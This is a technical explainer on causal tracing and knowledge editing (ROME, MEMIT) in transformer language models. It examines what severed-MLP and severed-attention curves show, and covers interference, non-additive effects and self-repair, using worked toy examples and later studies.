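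Meng and colleagues took editing success as confirmation of their tracing results. When they applied ROME at every combination of layer and token, edits at the last subject token worked best and generalised most at the 18th layer. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues compared five sets of MLP layers and found that editing more layers helped, that editing late layers was considerably worse, and that editing attention modules was also worse. Four of the five sets lay inside the region with high tracing effects, so this comparison is a weak test of whether that region is special.

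The ROME paper also contains a hint that the best layer to edit depends on the editing method. As a baseline, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a single MLP layer on the new fact using ordinary training. Their search favoured layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J. When they capped how much any weight could change, it favoured layer 0 in both. If the best layer to edit were simply the one where the model stores the fact, it should not change this much with the editing method.

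### Does tracing predict where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the connection fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and measured two things for each fact at each of nine layers. One was the success of a ROME edit at that layer, as a fraction of the greatest possible improvement:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{new}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}$$

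Here $o_{\text{new}}$ is the false answer that the edit should install. The other was the tracing effect, expressed as a share of what the noise had removed:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{\mathrm{IE}}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

To get the indirect effect, they restored MLP outputs in windows of five adjacent layers and kept the largest value over all tokens. They number layers from 1, and Meng and colleagues number them from 0, so ROME's default layer in GPT-J changes from 5 to 6, and the MEMIT range changes from 3 to 8 to 4 to 9.

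Facts with a large tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to edit there, although they should be if tracing found the right place to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effect well outside the range of layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits inside the range still worked.

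Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to measure how much of the variation in edit success each factor explains. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the total to 94.8%.

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the variation that choice of layer explains is therefore probably the difference between the last layer and all the others, and where nearly every edit succeeds, there is little left for tracing to predict. But the result also held under conditions with more variation, when Hase and colleagues repeated the test with MEMIT, two kinds of fine-tuning, and variants of the task such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these conditions, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average,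 and adding the tracing effect never contributed more than 3.2 percentage points. They also got the same result with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, other measures of edit quality, different window sizes, and tracing at the last subject token only.

The connection was clearest for a task called Fact Forcing, in which the edit must make the model give the correct answer despite a noisy subject. This closely resembles what a restored run does, yet tracing added only about 3 points.

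To explain this, Hase and colleagues propose that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the hidden state. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues suggested something similar in the ROME paper, that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. But Meng and colleagues cite a finding that reordering a transformer's layers changes its behaviour very little, while Hase and colleagues cite work in which arbitrary swaps badly damaged performance. Hase and colleagues therefore call their own hypothesis surprising, and they leave it untested.

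The objection does not apply to the severed curves, because Hase and colleagues restored windows of MLP outputs without freezing anything and so had no severed run to compare with the original one. They do not reject causal tracing as a way to study recall. They credit it with showing the role of early and middle MLPs at the last subject token, and they note that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights would best alter the model's output.

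The objection weakens the use of successful edits as support for the tracing results. If an edit at layer 6 works equally well for a fact that peaks at layer 2 and one that peaks at layer 18, its success does not show that the model stores either fact at layer 6. As evidence about recall, the severing results therefore have to be judged without ROME's editing scores. The objection also makes it unlikely that the size of a fact's MLP gap could identify the best layer to edit, although Hase and colleagues did not test this directly. It is a weaker argument against using average curves to choose one layer, or one range, for a whole model, because their regressions show that a good fixed layer works for nearly all facts.

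### Later evidence on which layers to edit

Later work supports the idea of a good fixed layer. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used R-ROME, a later version of ROME, to edit facts from five datasets at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They compared the best single layer for a whole dataset with the best layer for each fact. In GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, the best fixed layer was 18. Models edited at that layer reproduced 98.7% of the target text, compared with 100% when the layer was chosen separately for each fact. On the other four datasets, the best fixed layers were 15, 17, 19 and 19. Layer 18 was therefore a good choice for ROME in GPT-2 XL, whatever the reason for it.

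Results for the other models are less consistent. The best fixed layer ranged from 4 to 19 in LLaMA2-7B and from 13 to 35 in Gemma3-12B, depending on the dataset. Some of this spread means little, because many layers score almost the same. On CounterFact, layer 35 of Gemma3-12B scored 100% and layer 8 scored 99.4%. The best layer also depends on the goal of the edit. In GPT-2 XL, edits to layer 47, the last, disturbed unrelated facts least on all five datasets, presumably because a change to the last subject token there comes too late to affect much.

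Causal tracing was a usable but imperfect way to find good layers to edit. Datta and colleagues compared it with their own method, which computes the gradients of the model's error on the old answer and on the new answer with respect to each layer's weights, and picks the layer where both gradients are large and point the same way. Averaged over datasets and editing methods in GPT-2 XL, their method improved the overall editing score by only 1.94% over tracing, and tracing did better than choosing layers at random. The difference was larger on the WikiBio dataset, where R-ROME edits to GPT-2 XL scored 68.9% at the layer chosen by tracing, 74.8% at the layer chosen by gradients and 82.6% at the best fixed layer. Tracing can also take about as long as trying every layer, which removes much of the practical reason to use it.

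Tracing is even less stable for single facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts, reports results for three prompts about the Eiffel Tower. Tracing pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a sentence about the most iconic structure in Paris. Two wordings of the Space Needle fact gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but they show that the layer found with one prompt can differ from the layer found with another wording of the same fact.

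Researchers still use tracing to choose layers to edit, generally by averaging. *Moir* (2026), on editing facts across different subject areas, traced the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models and chose for each the six adjacent layers with the largest total indirect effect at the last subject token. It edited only the instruction-tuned versions. In Llama-3.1-8B the effect was concentrated in layers 2 to 8, peaking at layer 4. Park and Jo traced their diffusion models but chose the edit layers by trying them, because the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly.

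Choosing which layers to edit more carefully can bring only a small gain. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three rules for choosing layers in Gemma3, using an editor with trained auxiliary networks. Edits succeeded in 94.8% of cases in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers chosen by tracing and 96.0% in layers chosen separately for each input. The choice made more difference on one measure of generalisation, where the scores were 70.9, 75.0 and 76.3.

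Severed curves are also still used to choose which layers to edit. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited facts in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google, to study how the model's internal features change. They repeated the severing experiment and chose layers 3 to 10, where the difference between severing the MLPs and severing attention is largest. The MEMIT paper instead compares severed MLPs with no severing, though the two differences are the same if severing attention changes nothing. Friedman and Song also ran MEMIT on eight candidate ranges of layers, using the same 1,000 CounterFact records each time, and compared the edits directly.

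## How should the gap between the curves be read?

The gap at a layer is the unsevered effect minus the severed effect when the experimenter restores the state after that layer. Severing changes only the MLPs above the restored state, so the gap at layer 5 depends on the MLPs from layer 6 upwards. A large gap at layer 5 therefore does not by itself show that the MLP in layer 5 matters, though MEMIT's choice of layers depends on roughly that reading.

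### The gap as a joint effect

Let $G(l)$ be the gap at layer $l$ when the experimenter severs the MLPs at the last subject token $i$. From the definitions of the two effects,

$$G(l) = \mathrm{IE}(l) - \mathrm{IE}_{\text{MLP severed}}(l) = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_{*,\,h_i^{(l)},\,m_{i*}^{(k)}\,(k>l)}[o]$$

Subtracting one curve from the other cancels the corrupted baseline and leaves a comparison of two runs that differ only in the MLPs at "le" above layer $l$. The gap is therefore the joint effect of all those MLPs. In GPT-2 XL, the gap at layer 15 is the joint effect of 32 MLPs, and the gap at layer 1 is that of 46.

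The MLP in layer $l$ is not among them. When the experimenter moves the restoration up from layer $l-1$ to layer $l$, that MLP leaves the frozen group and becomes part of the restored state. The gap changes over this step by

$$G(l-1) - G(l) = \left[\mathrm{IE}_{\text{MLP severed}}(l) - \mathrm{IE}_{\text{MLP severed}}(l-1)\right] - \left[\mathrm{IE}(l) - \mathrm{IE}(l-1)\right]$$

If the unsevered curve is flat between the two layers, the last bracket is zero, and the gap shrinks by the amount the severed curve rises. An MLP's own contribution therefore appears as a drop in the gap at its layer.

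### A six-layer example

In an invented model with layers numbered 1 to 6, attention in layer 1 completes the name at "le" by collecting information from "Space" and "Need". The MLPs in layers 3, 4 and 5 then add 2, 3 and 1 units of the answer if the name is clean, and nothing if it is noisy. The other MLPs add nothing in either case. Attention in layer 6 copies whatever has built up at "le" to the final token.

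If the experimenter restores "le" after any of layers 1 to 5 and severs nothing, all 6 units arrive, because each unit is either already in the restored state or produced by the later MLPs. If the MLPs are severed, only the units already in the restored state arrive.

| Restored after layer | Unsevered | MLPs severed | Gap | Drop in the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
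| 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The last column reproduces the contributions of the MLPs: 0, 2, 3 and 1. The gap itself is largest at layers 1 and 2, whose MLPs add nothing. (Severing attention would leave every effect at 6, although nothing in this model works without the attention in layer 1.)

Real curves are harder to read, partly because moving the restoration from layer $l-1$ to layer $l$ also changes what attention adds at "le". In the severed run restored at layer $l-1$, attention in layer $l$ still uses the noisy vectors at "Space" and "Need". In the run restored at layer $l$, the restored state already includes that attention's clean output. A drop in the gap therefore reflects the whole layer, and attributing all of it to the MLP assumes that attention contributed little.

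In real models, the unsevered curve also falls to zero at the last layer, so the gap has to close towards the top whatever the MLPs do. A closing gap is evidence about MLPs only if the unsevered effect is still well above zero where the curves meet. Meng and colleagues report that in GPT-2 XL the higher states keep most of their effect with the MLPs severed, so there the gap closes at least partly because their effect no longer depends on MLPs.

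### The largest gap as a guide to editing

MEMIT's rule, which Meng and colleagues applied to GPT-J, is to edit the layers where the gap is largest. Applying it to the six-layer model gives layers 1 and 2, which both come before all the MLPs that supply the answer.

In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. If the gap were perfectly flat over that range, layers 4 to 8 would add nothing that later tokens could use directly, and the model would produce the answer in MLPs from layer 9 upwards, which MEMIT does not edit. Without published values, readers cannot check how flat the gap is. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits layer 18, near the point where the severed curve recovers, which fits the reading supported by the example much better.

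MEMIT's rule is partly defensible, because MLPs in a range where the gap is flat may still contribute to the answer. Suppose that in the six-layer model the MLP in layer 3 adds no units but turns the name into a form that the MLP in layer 4 can recognise, and the MLP in layer 4 then adds all 6 units. The severed curve is now 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, and the gap is 6, 6, 6, 0, 0. The whole drop occurs at layer 4, although removing either MLP would destroy the answer. The drop marks the layer where the answer first appears in a form that needs no further MLPs. The curves look the same whether an MLP below that layer prepares the input or does nothing.

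This chain resembles the account of keys and values that Meng and colleagues gave for GPT-2 XL. But MEMIT writes the new answer into layers where, on that account, the model mostly builds keys. The edits work anyway, which is less puzzling because Hase and colleagues found that tracing hardly predicts where an edit succeeds. They got nearly identical results when they repeated their analysis on only those facts whose tracing effects fall within a few layers, so that MEMIT could edit all of the layers involved.

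### Wrong content in the frozen outputs

Unlike the corrupted MLP in the first version of the example, which adds nothing, real MLPs always add something, and given a noisy name they may add evidence for the wrong answer. When the Space Needle prompt was corrupted, the top predictions were "Los" and "San", so the MLPs may well have been adding support for other cities.

To include this, let the MLPs in layers 3, 4 and 5 each add −0.5 units when their input is noisy, and 2, 3 and 1 units respectively, as before, when it is clean. The corrupted run now ends at −1.5 instead of 0. The unsevered restored run still ends at 6, so the effect is 7.5. When the experimenter restores layer 3 and freezes the MLPs above it, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the effect is 2.5.

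| Restored after layer | Unsevered | MLPs severed | Gap | Drop in the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | – |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Each drop now overstates what the MLP supplies by half a unit, because the gap includes both the right content that the frozen MLPs fail to add and the wrong content they do add. This interference accounts for 1.5 of the 7.5 units at layer 1. An MLP that never supplies any of the answer, but adds −0.5 when its input is noisy, would produce a drop of half a unit and look as if it stored a little of the fact.

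*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects that replacing a module's output can have. Deletion removes information that later layers need, and spoofing inserts information that misleads them. Spoofing can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one. It can also produce a combination of signals that never occurred in training, because the inserted information contradicts what the rest of the network still carries. Severing is likely to cause such a combination, since the vector at "le" contains a clean name together with MLP outputs computed for a noisy one.

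"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" separates the damage caused by deleting a module's information from the damage caused by spoofing, where the replacement output misleads later layers. It replaces the module's output with a constant vector, the same for every prompt, trained to do as little damage as possible. The constant contains no information about the prompt, so deletion is complete, and the remaining damage includes as little spoofing as any constant allows. The test used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For the median module, the trained constant did only 11.1% as much damage as setting the output to zero, 33.0% as much as using the average output, and 17.7% as much as using the output from another random prompt. Most of the damage from these common replacements was therefore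 spoofing.

Li and Janson's comparison includes a fourth replacement, the closest match to severing, which takes the output from a version of the same prompt with different names. The trained constant did 88.9% as much damage as this replacement, so spoofing was a small part of the total. Interference may still matter in severing, for two reasons. Severing takes its outputs from a prompt with random noise, which is further from ordinary text than a prompt with different names. It also freezes dozens of modules together, and when Li and Janson replaced many connections at once, the trained constants did much less damage than the changed names.

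The amount of interference also depends on how the subject is corrupted. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) adapted severing to Mamba, a language model without attention or MLP modules. Instead of adding noise, they replace the subject with another, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé in a prompt about which sport he played. The frozen outputs may then push directly towards "soccer", which competes with the correct answer, "basketball". Sen Sharma et al. interpret a large gap as a sign that the severed part plays a strong role in recall, but some of that gap may reflect the strength of the wrong answer.

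Interference can also reduce the gap. If the MLPs' corrupted outputs happen to support the right answer, as they might when the prompt alone makes "Paris" a good guess, freezing the MLPs at those outputs reduces the answer's probability less. A later MLP may even respond to the clean name by lowering the answer's probability. Severing that MLP raises the probability, and the gap can become negative. The gap therefore measures the net effect of the severed modules, some of which may raise the answer's probability while others lower it.

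### Why the contributions may not add up

In the example, each drop comes from a single MLP and the drops add up to the full gap, because the example measures the answer in units that add. Causal tracing measures probability, which does not add this way.

A language model computes a score for each possible next token, exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. Suppose each unit in the original example is one point of the score for "Seattle", and the exponentiated scores of all other tokens always sum to $e^2$. If the MLPs supply $s$ units, the probability of "Seattle" is

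$$p(s) = \frac{e^s}{e^s + e^2}$$

The corrupted run has $s = 0$ and gives 12%, and the clean run has $s = 6$ and gives 98%. The gap at layers 1 and 2 is 86 points. Several ways of dividing it among the three MLPs are reasonable, and each way starts from a state restored after layer 2.

| MLP | Score added | Drop in the gap at its layer | Gain from freeing only this MLP | Loss from freezing only this MLP |
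| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 3 | 2 | 38 points | 38 points | 10 points |
| Layer 4 | 3 | 45 points | 61 points | 25 points |
| Layer 5 | 1 | 3 points | 15 points | 3 points |
| Sum | 6 | 86 points | 114 points | 38 points |

Each column is an accurate measurement, but the columns disagree because the same change in score moves the probability a lot near 50% and very little near 98%. The drops in the gap add up to the whole gap, as they always do when both curves meet at the top. But they assign credit in order from the lowest layer to the highest, so the MLP in layer 5 gets only 3 points because the probability is already at 95% before it is counted. Measuring the score instead would recover the values 2, 3 and 1 in this model.

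Changing the scale does not help when the modules themselves interact, as in the chain where the MLP in layer 4 needs the output of the MLP in layer 3. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, tested for such interactions in GPT-2 small. They replaced the outputs of two components together, measured the effect, and subtracted the effects of replacing each one alone:

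$$\ell(\{i,j\}) - \ell(\{i\}) - \ell(\{j\})$$

If the effects were additive, the result would be zero. For pairs of attention heads in layers 6, 8 and 9, it was close to zero, between roughly −0.0004 and 0.005. For pairs of whole MLP layers, it ranged from about −37 to 11.

These numbers do not transfer directly to severing, because Yan and colleagues were measuring gender bias. Their metric $\ell$ is a ratio that compares how strongly the model prefers one continuation over another, such as "he" over "she" after "The nurse said that", before and after the intervention. If replacing one MLP multiplies this ratio by $1+a$, replacing another multiplies it by $1+b$, and the two do not interact, replacing both multiplies it by $(1+a)(1+b)$. The formula above then gives $ab$, which is large when both effects are large. Some of the apparent interaction between MLPs may therefore come from the metric,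 and attention heads may look additive mostly because each has a small effect. The two experiments also used different sets of sentences.

A second result from the same paper is closer to factual recall. Yan and colleagues looked for the sets of MLP neurons with the largest joint effect on 200 CounterFact facts in DistilGPT2, a small six-layer model. When they ranked neurons by individual effect, the top 5% scored 25 on their measure and the top 15% scored 22. Sets chosen by a search for joint effect scored 62 and 1,142 at those sizes. Neurons with small individual effects can therefore have a large effect together, at least on this measure. They also found that about half of the components they studied raised their metric and the rest lowered it.

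One strength of the severing experiment is that it measures a joint effect, because it freezes all the MLPs above a layer at once. However, it does not determine a unique split of that effect between layers. The drops in the gap can show roughly where the transition occurs, but they do not support a claim that layer 17 contributes twice as much as layer 16.

### Averages, confidence intervals and scale

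The published curves average over hundreds of facts. Suppose half the facts in the six-layer model get all 6 units from the MLP in layer 3, and the other half get all 6 from the MLP in layer 5. The average severed curve is 0, 0, 3, 3, 6, and the average gap is 6, 6, 3, 3, 0. A model in which every fact gets 3 units from each of these MLPs produces the same averages. A gradual decline in the average gap may therefore come from sharp drops that occur at different layers for different facts.

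The layer with the largest tracing effect varies widely between facts, so an average gap may hide differences between them. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) extended the tracing analysis to several types of information and found the pattern less stable than the ROME paper suggests. The averages separated the two module types, but many individual traces did not show an early MLP site and a late attention site. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that a large unexplained effect on some inputs may mean that the model handles them by a different mechanism, which is a reason to study them separately. For severing, this would mean finding the layer at which each fact's gap falls below half its maximum and plotting the distribution of those layers before averaging.

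Averages also need confidence intervals. For ordinary traces of GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues plotted 95% intervals and found that the peaks at both sites were clearly distinct from the other states. The gap needs its own interval because it is a difference between two measurements of the same facts with the same noise. Suppose each effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across facts, and the severed and unsevered effects have a correlation of 0.9. With 1,000 facts, the interval is about ±1.2 points around each curve but only about ±0.6 around the gap, so the gap can be clearly above zero even when the curves' intervals overlap. The ten noise draws for each fact are not independent facts, so the calculation should average them first and use 1,000 observations, not 10,000.

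A confidence interval is just as important when there is no visible gap between the curves. The flat attention result in GPT-J rules out only shifts large enough for an experiment with 501 facts to detect.

The size of a gap is hard to interpret without the total effect. In GPT-2 XL, noise lowers the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 points on average, so a gap of 8 points is 43% of the total effect. In a more confident model, where noise lowered it by 60 points, the same gap would be 13%. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore divide the indirect effect by the total effect, as Hase and colleagues do.

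The normalised gap also depends on whether you average before or after dividing by the total effect. Suppose one fact has a total effect of 90 points and a gap of 45, and another has a total effect of 10 points and a gap of 10. The average gap divided by the average total effect is 55%, but the average of the two fractions is 75%. The first method gives more weight to facts the model predicts with high confidence. The second weights all facts equally, but it becomes unstable when the noise barely changes the answer. If the total effect is 1 point, a random fluctuation of 2 points in the gap counts as 200%. Papers that report normalised gaps should state which method they use and whether they exclude facts with small total effects.

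### Needed, but not necessarily stored

A gap that is large, has a narrow interval and appears in most facts supports the claim that, when this state is restored and the rest of the name is still noisy, recovering the answer requires the later MLPs at this token to respond.

Whether the MLPs are needed depends on the restored state. In the six-layer model, the MLP in layer 4 is needed if the experimenter restores layer 3 but not if they restore layer 4. The noise also disables alternative routes. In a clean run, "Space" and "Need" carry intact vectors, and attention at the final token might gather enough from them to answer without the MLPs at "le". Because a severed run starts from a damaged model, it cannot show whether the intact model has a backup route.

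The gap does not establish that the fact is stored in the MLPs, meaning that the weights of particular MLPs encode the connection between the Space Needle and Seattle. Suppose instead that the MLPs in layers 3, 4 and 5 have weights that encode nothing about cities and only assemble an increasingly precise identifier for the Space Needle. The weights of the attention module in layer 6 then convert that identifier into "Seattle" as they copy it to the final token. If a more complete identifier yields proportionally more of the answer, restoring and severing produce the same numbers as before: 6 everywhere without severing, and 0, 0, 2, 5, 6 with it. The MLPs at "le" are just as necessary as before, but the fact is now stored in the attention weights.

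*Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) treats the gap as evidence of storage. It repeats the severing experiment at the last corrupted token and reports a marked difference in the curves when it severs attention in layers 10 to 20. It concludes that the attention parameters in these layers help store the model's memory of relations, such as "is located in". But attention modules bring in information from other tokens, so freezing them would produce a gap even if the knowledge were stored elsewhere and attention only delivered it. By the decomposition above, a gap in layers 10 to 20 also reflects attention modules in later layers, so the range does not identify the modules responsible.

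Evidence that MLPs store facts would have to come from experiments on their weights, and successful edits do not provide it. A more direct test would be to damage the weights of the MLPs in question and check whether the model loses these facts but still recognises the subjects. Severing can narrow the search, because MLPs that are not needed at the last subject token are unlikely to store facts that the model reads there.

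### Curve patterns and their interpretation

The table assumes severed MLPs at the last subject token and a gap whose confidence interval excludes zero wherever the pattern includes one.

| Pattern | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsevered effect high, severed effect near zero | From this state, the answer requires MLPs in higher layers | Which of those MLPs, and whether they store the fact |
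| Gap shrinks at a layer while the unsevered curve stays flat | This layer adds content that later tokens can use without further MLPs | How much is right content and how much is the removal of interference; whether attention in that layer contributed |
| Gap stays large and flat over several layers | These layers add little that is directly usable | Whether their MLPs are idle or prepare inputs for later ones |
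| Gap closes while both effects stay high | The restored state no longer needs later MLPs | Which earlier modules put the answer there |
| Gap closes because both effects fall to zero | The state at this token no longer affects the answer | Anything about the role of MLPs |
| Severed effect higher than unsevered effect | On balance, the later MLPs lower the answer's probability when they respond to the restored state | Whether they suppress the answer or the frozen outputs happen to favour it |

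## Why can the attention curve stay flat when attention matters?

Freezing the attention outputs at the last subject token, "le", left the curve almost unchanged in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. So once the experimenter has restored "le", the recovery of the answer hardly depends on how later attention there responds. Attention at "le" may still matter in an ordinary run, because the experiment compares two damaged runs, and the damage may stop attention from having its usual effect in both. Some of the reasons the curve can stay flat have been published, mostly as general warnings about patching (copying internal values from one run into another). The others follow from the procedure.

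### The restored state already contains the name

An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. Leaving out normalisation, one head's output at token $i$ in layer $k$ is

$$a_i^{(k)} = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{(k)}\, V^{(k)} h_j^{(k-1)}$$

where $V^{(k)}$ is a learned matrix and the weights $\alpha_{ij}^{(k)}$ sum to one. The weights set how much the head takes from each token, and the head computes them by comparing the vector at $i$ with the vectors at the tokens it can draw on.

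Suppose the experimenter restores "le" after layer $l$. At every higher layer, the vectors at "The", "Space" and "Need" are still noisy, and they are the same as in the corrupted run. With a tilde for the restored run and a star for the corrupted run, the head's output at "le" changes by

$$\tilde a_i^{(k)} - a_{i*}^{(k)} = \sum_{j<i}\left(\tilde\alpha_{ij} - \alpha_{ij*}\right) V h_{j*} + \left(\tilde\alpha_{ii} V \tilde h_i - \alpha_{ii*} V h_{i*}\right)$$

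The sum is the effect of shifting attention weight among noisy vectors, and the last bracket is what the head takes from "le" itself. The clean vectors at "Space" and "Need" do not appear in the expression, so attention above layer $l$ cannot bring in the rest of the name, whether or not the experimenter freezes it. The restored vector already contains whatever attention gathered by layer $l$ in the clean run, and freezing does not change that.

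In the six-layer model, severing attention leaves the effect at 6 for a state restored after any of layers 1 to 5, even though recall fails unless attention in layer 1 collects the name. Restoring only the embedding of "le" recovers nothing, because attention in layer 1 then reads the noisy "Space" and "Need". Freezing that attention doesn't change this result. The curves with and without severed attention therefore coincide everywhere, although replacing the output of layer 1's attention with its corrupted value in a clean run would remove all 6 units.

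The same limit applies to GPT-2 XL. Restoring the best single layer at "le" recovers 8.7 of the 18.6 points that the noise removes. Some of the other 9.9 points may depend on attention to clean vectors at the earlier name tokens, either from "le" or directly from later tokens. Severing attention at "le" cannot show how much, because those vectors are noisy in every run being compared.

Heimersheim and Nanda made this argument in general form with their "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, where restoring a late component hides the earlier one that supplied it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) describes a related feature in causal terms, which is that the skip connection provides a route around every component in a transformer. Neither point is specifically about severing, but the application to the attention curve follows from the formula above.

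Choe and colleagues criticise attention severing for not suppressing attention's influence enough, which they call a "critical limitation". They found that it barely reduced the effect in Qwen models, even though restoring early attention had helped a great deal. They suggest that information takes other paths when the experimenter blocks one. That could happen when an experimenter freezes only a few layers, but the original procedure leaves no other attention route into the token above the restored layer. A simpler explanation is that the restored vector already contained the result of the early attention.

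### Attention at the final token stays free

Severing attention at "le" leaves attention at "downtown" intact, so the flat curve is not evidence about the heads that carry the information to "downtown". In the six-layer model, attention in layer 6 is as necessary as attention in layer 1, but the experiment never severs the attention in layer 6.

Attention also matters in Meng and colleagues' account, where it copies the result to the final token. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) summarises work by Geva and colleagues that also found a critical flow of information from the middle and upper layers of the subject to the final token. The attention heads involved might copy an answer that the MLPs have already written at "le", or they might help to select it. The flat curve is compatible with both.

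### Noise can disrupt attention in both runs

Attention weights depend on comparisons between vectors, so noise can change which tokens a head attends to as well as the information it takes from them. Zhang and Nanda showed this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Certain heads at the final token, called Name Movers, copy the name they attend to. In clean runs, these heads gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

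They then restored the earlier heads that normally steer the Name Movers away from "John". When they had corrupted the prompt by swapping one name for another, this fully recovered the preference for "Mary" (1.04, where 1 is the clean run). When they had used noise, it recovered only 0.49. They suspect that noise also corrupted other information reaching the Name Movers, which restoring the steering heads could not correct.

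Severing in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also uses noise. If the noise keeps a head at "le" from working even after the experimenter restores the vector there, freezing the head's output changes nothing. This is an inference from a different task and a smaller model, but replacing the subject with another name instead of adding noise would be an easy test.

### Self-repair

Freezing or removing a module can also have little effect because later modules make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts from CounterFact. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the final token with its output from another prompt, drawing on 15 alternative prompts. For each layer, they compared two quantities:

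- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer.
- The total effect is how far that score changes when they replace the output and let all later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of replacing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, although it should be at least as large if the replacement also disrupts the layers that depend on it. In one example, when the output of attention layer 18 was replaced, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. The late MLPs, which tend to lower the score of the top answer in a normal run, lowered it less when an attention layer that supported this answer was removed. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The direct effect of the removed attention layer predicted the response best at layer 23 of 32, where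 it explained 92% of the variance.

A toy model in the same paper shows how this can hide an important component. Let the output be

$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

where $x$ normally equals the input $u$. If $f$ is 0 while $x = u$ and becomes $u$ otherwise, then setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged, although $x$ supplied all of it in the normal run.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to individual attention heads and ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head takes away 0.5 points of direct effect but the score falls by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. In models of several families and sizes, many heads in the later layers showed some repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes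 removing a head raised the score.

Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation, a step that divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Freezing the outputs of all later attention and MLP modules does not prevent this, and severing does not freeze the normalisation either.

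Researchers disagree about the cause of the rest. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that the repairing components are active all along. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models, weakening the signal from a few key neurons by degrees and measuring how other components' contributions changed. Within the range of normal activity, the contribution of a component $r$ was close to a straight line:

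$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal (1 in the clean run, 0 when removed, −1 when reversed), and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope counteracts the signal in the clean run, and counteracts it less when the signal weakens. This kind of repair scales with the damage, so it would shrink attention's effect but not necessarily hide it.

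### Does self-repair matter when every layer is frozen?

The Hydra effect, in which one attention layer compensates for another, cannot happen at "le" while the experimenter holds all the attention there fixed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much freezing the substitutes can matter. On the same name-completion task in GPT-2 small, removing the three main Name Mover heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The preference also fell sharply when the main heads were removed and the heads that the paper's method identified as backups were frozen at their original outputs.

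Repair also seems to have a limit. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from a small model, Pythia-410M, one after another. Other heads normally lower the probability of a word the model is about to copy. This suppression weakened with each removal, and after the tenth almost none was left to release.

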